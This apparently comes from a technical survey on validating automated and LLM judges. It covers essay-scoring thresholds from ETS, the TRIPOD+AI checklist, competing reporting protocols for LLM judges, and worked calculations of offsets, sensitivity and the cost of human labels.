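Testing companies have used computers to score essays since the 1990s, and they had to show that a machine's marks could stand beside human ones. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer set out the criteria of the Educational Testing Service, the American company behind the GRE and TOEFL exams:

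- Quadratic weighted kappa and Pearson's correlation between machine and human scores should each be at least 0.70.
- Neither should be more than 0.10 below the corresponding figure for two human raters.
- The difference between the machine and human averages should be at most 0.15 standard deviations.
- Within each subgroup of test takers, that difference should be at most 0.10 standard deviations.

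The threshold is 0.70 because a machine with that correlation accounts for about half the variance in human scores, the point at which signal begins to outweigh noise. The cap of 0.15 keeps the machine's average score close to the human average, so that the two can share a scale. The subgroup cap is stricter because a machine can be right on average while favouring, for example, speakers of one language over speakers of another.

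Weighted kappa already penalises an offset, so a separate cap may seem redundant. But if the correlation is r and the spreads match, an offset of d standard deviations gives

weighted kappa = r / (1 + d²/2)

With a correlation of 0.9, kappa stays above 0.70 until the offset reaches 0.76 standard deviations, five times the cap. A strong correlation can therefore keep kappa high despite an offset that would change many students' marks.

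The cap would also exclude some of the LLM judges in earlier sections. GPT's scores for conference papers, for instance, were 1.3 standard deviations above the human average.

Academic research on essay scoring has often been less strict than the framework. The Hewlett Foundation's 2012 contest, whose essays became a standard dataset, ranked programs by quadratic weighted kappa alone, as did a successor contest in 2024.

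### Clinical prediction

TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on models that predict patients' health. Under the checklist, researchers should specify how they measured performance, such as discrimination (how well a model separates patients who have the event from those who don't), calibration and clinical utility. They should also report confidence intervals and results for key subgroups. Unlike the essay-scoring framework, TRIPOD+AI sets no pass marks, because it covers what a paper should report, not whether a hospital should use the model.

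Calibration belongs on the list because doctors act on the predicted risk itself, as with the 7.5 percent threshold for statins. But researchers don't always follow a checklist. The first version of TRIPOD appeared in 2015, and Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared machine learning with logistic regression. Sixty-four reported AUROC, and 56 did not address calibration. These studies predate TRIPOD+AI, so they don't show how well researchers follow the current version.

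### Competing proposals for LLM judges

Norman and colleagues, who found highly repeatable judges that favoured one position, propose a five-step minimum protocol:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the main figure, alongside any percent agreement.
2. Show the judge each pair in both orders and report how far its choice of the first position departs from 50 percent.
3. Run the judge at least three times at a temperature of zero, without stored responses.
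4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, confirm that the departure in step 2 is below 10 percentage points.

Step 2 is an offset check that needs no human labels. When the judge sees every pair in both orders, the better answer comes first exactly half the time, so a judge with no offset would pick the first answer half the time. The protocol has no equivalent check for scores or pass rates. Norman and colleagues leave calibration to future work because most providers don't release the token probabilities they would need, but a judge's offset from human scores can be calculated from the scores alone.

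Collot and colleagues reject kappa and recommend balanced accuracy, because kappa changes with the share of good answers. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Collot and colleagues limit their argument to judges that grade one answer at a time, while Norman and colleagues tested judges that compare two. Suppose the better answer is equally likely to be in either position and there are no ties. Chance agreement is then one-half whatever the judge does, so

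kappa = 2 × accuracy − 1 = Youden's J

and kappa and balanced accuracy rank judges identically. They can disagree when one label is much more common than the other, as in most pass/fail grading.

Neither gives the offset in a pass rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which showed how sharing one correction between two models can go wrong, has a seven-point checklist that comes closer. It asks researchers to:

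- say whether they corrected the judge's results, and how;
- treat estimates for one model separately from comparisons between models;
- describe the human-labelled set and say whether several models share it;
- give confidence intervals and explain which sources of chance they cover;
- report sensitivity, specificity and J;
- report the difference in J between compared models;
- weaken their claims if these figures look bad.

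Reporting sensitivity and specificity largely settles the dispute over kappa, because a reader who has these two rates and the true pass rate can calculate kappa, balanced accuracy and the offset.

The medical framework from Li and colleagues adds ongoing checks. Users regularly score a fixed set of cases, investigate any departure of more than 5 percent from the original results, and repeat the full validation before adopting a new version of the judge. These checks would catch a model upgrade that made the judge harsher, but not an offset present from the start.

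### What to report for each use

These proposals mostly give one list of recommendations for all judges, but different uses need different evidence. The table combines those recommendations with the results of earlier sections.

| Use | What to report | Which answers people should label |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Share of system pairs in the human order; differences between the systems' offsets, with intervals | Answers from every system, especially the closest competitors |
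| Reporting a pass rate | Signed offset with an interval; sensitivity and specificity; corrected pass rate | A random sample of the answers under evaluation |
| Applying a threshold | Sensitivity and specificity at that threshold; share of passed answers that are bad | A random sample, with extra answers that score near the threshold |
| Providing a reward | Accuracy on answers to the same prompt; spread of rewards compared with run-to-run noise | Current answers from the model in training, including those with the highest rewards |

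Answers that score far from a cut-off provide little information about errors close to it, so it helps to label extra answers near the cut-off. The researcher then has to weight the results so that the extra answers don't distort the overall error rates.

Suppose people and an AI judge both grade a random sample of 200 answers. People pass 130, and the judge passes 124 of those 130 and 22 of the 70 that people fail. A typical paper would report 86 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.68. The same labels also give a sensitivity of 95 percent, a specificity of 69 percent and an offset of +8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 13. If the judge then passes 72 percent of another 1,000 answers from the same source, the corrected pass rate is 64 percent, give or take 6 points.

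### What the labels cost

Measuring an overall offset requires no labels beyond those that a correlation already needs. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of s, the 95 percent margin of error for the offset after n labels is

1.96 × s / √n

With a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 labels give a margin of 0.39 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. If each label is the average of three people's ratings, 100 labels require 300 ratings.

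The essay-scoring caps require more labels. If human scores also have a standard deviation of 2, the overall cap of 0.15 standard deviations is 0.3 points. Ruling out a true offset larger than that takes about 170 labels, even if the measured offset is zero. The subgroup cap of 0.2 points requires about 385 labels for each subgroup.

Comparing systems multiplies the number of labels needed, because labels for one system's answers don't show how the judge scores another's. Measuring ten systems' offsets to within 0.4 points takes about 1,000 labels, or 100 per system. A ranking depends on the differences between offsets, and 100 labels per system give a margin of 0.55 points for each difference. Reducing that margin to 0.4 points takes about 190 labels per system, or 1,900 in all. Each system added later needs its own set of labels.

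Some study designs need fewer human labels. If people score the systems' answers to the same questions, errors that depend on the question partly cancel. When the judge's errors on two systems' answers have a correlation of 0.5, using the same questions halves the number of labels needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of answer on which the judge predicts them poorly. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half the answers and 3 for the other half. Collecting 25 labels from the first half and 75 from the second then gives the same precision as 125 labels divided equally.

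Reusing one system's labels for all the others would save much more labeling, but it works only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, checking this requires labels for each system, which reduces the saving. Once researchers have shown that the judge's error rates are stable across a set of systems, they can share labels in later evaluations of those systems.
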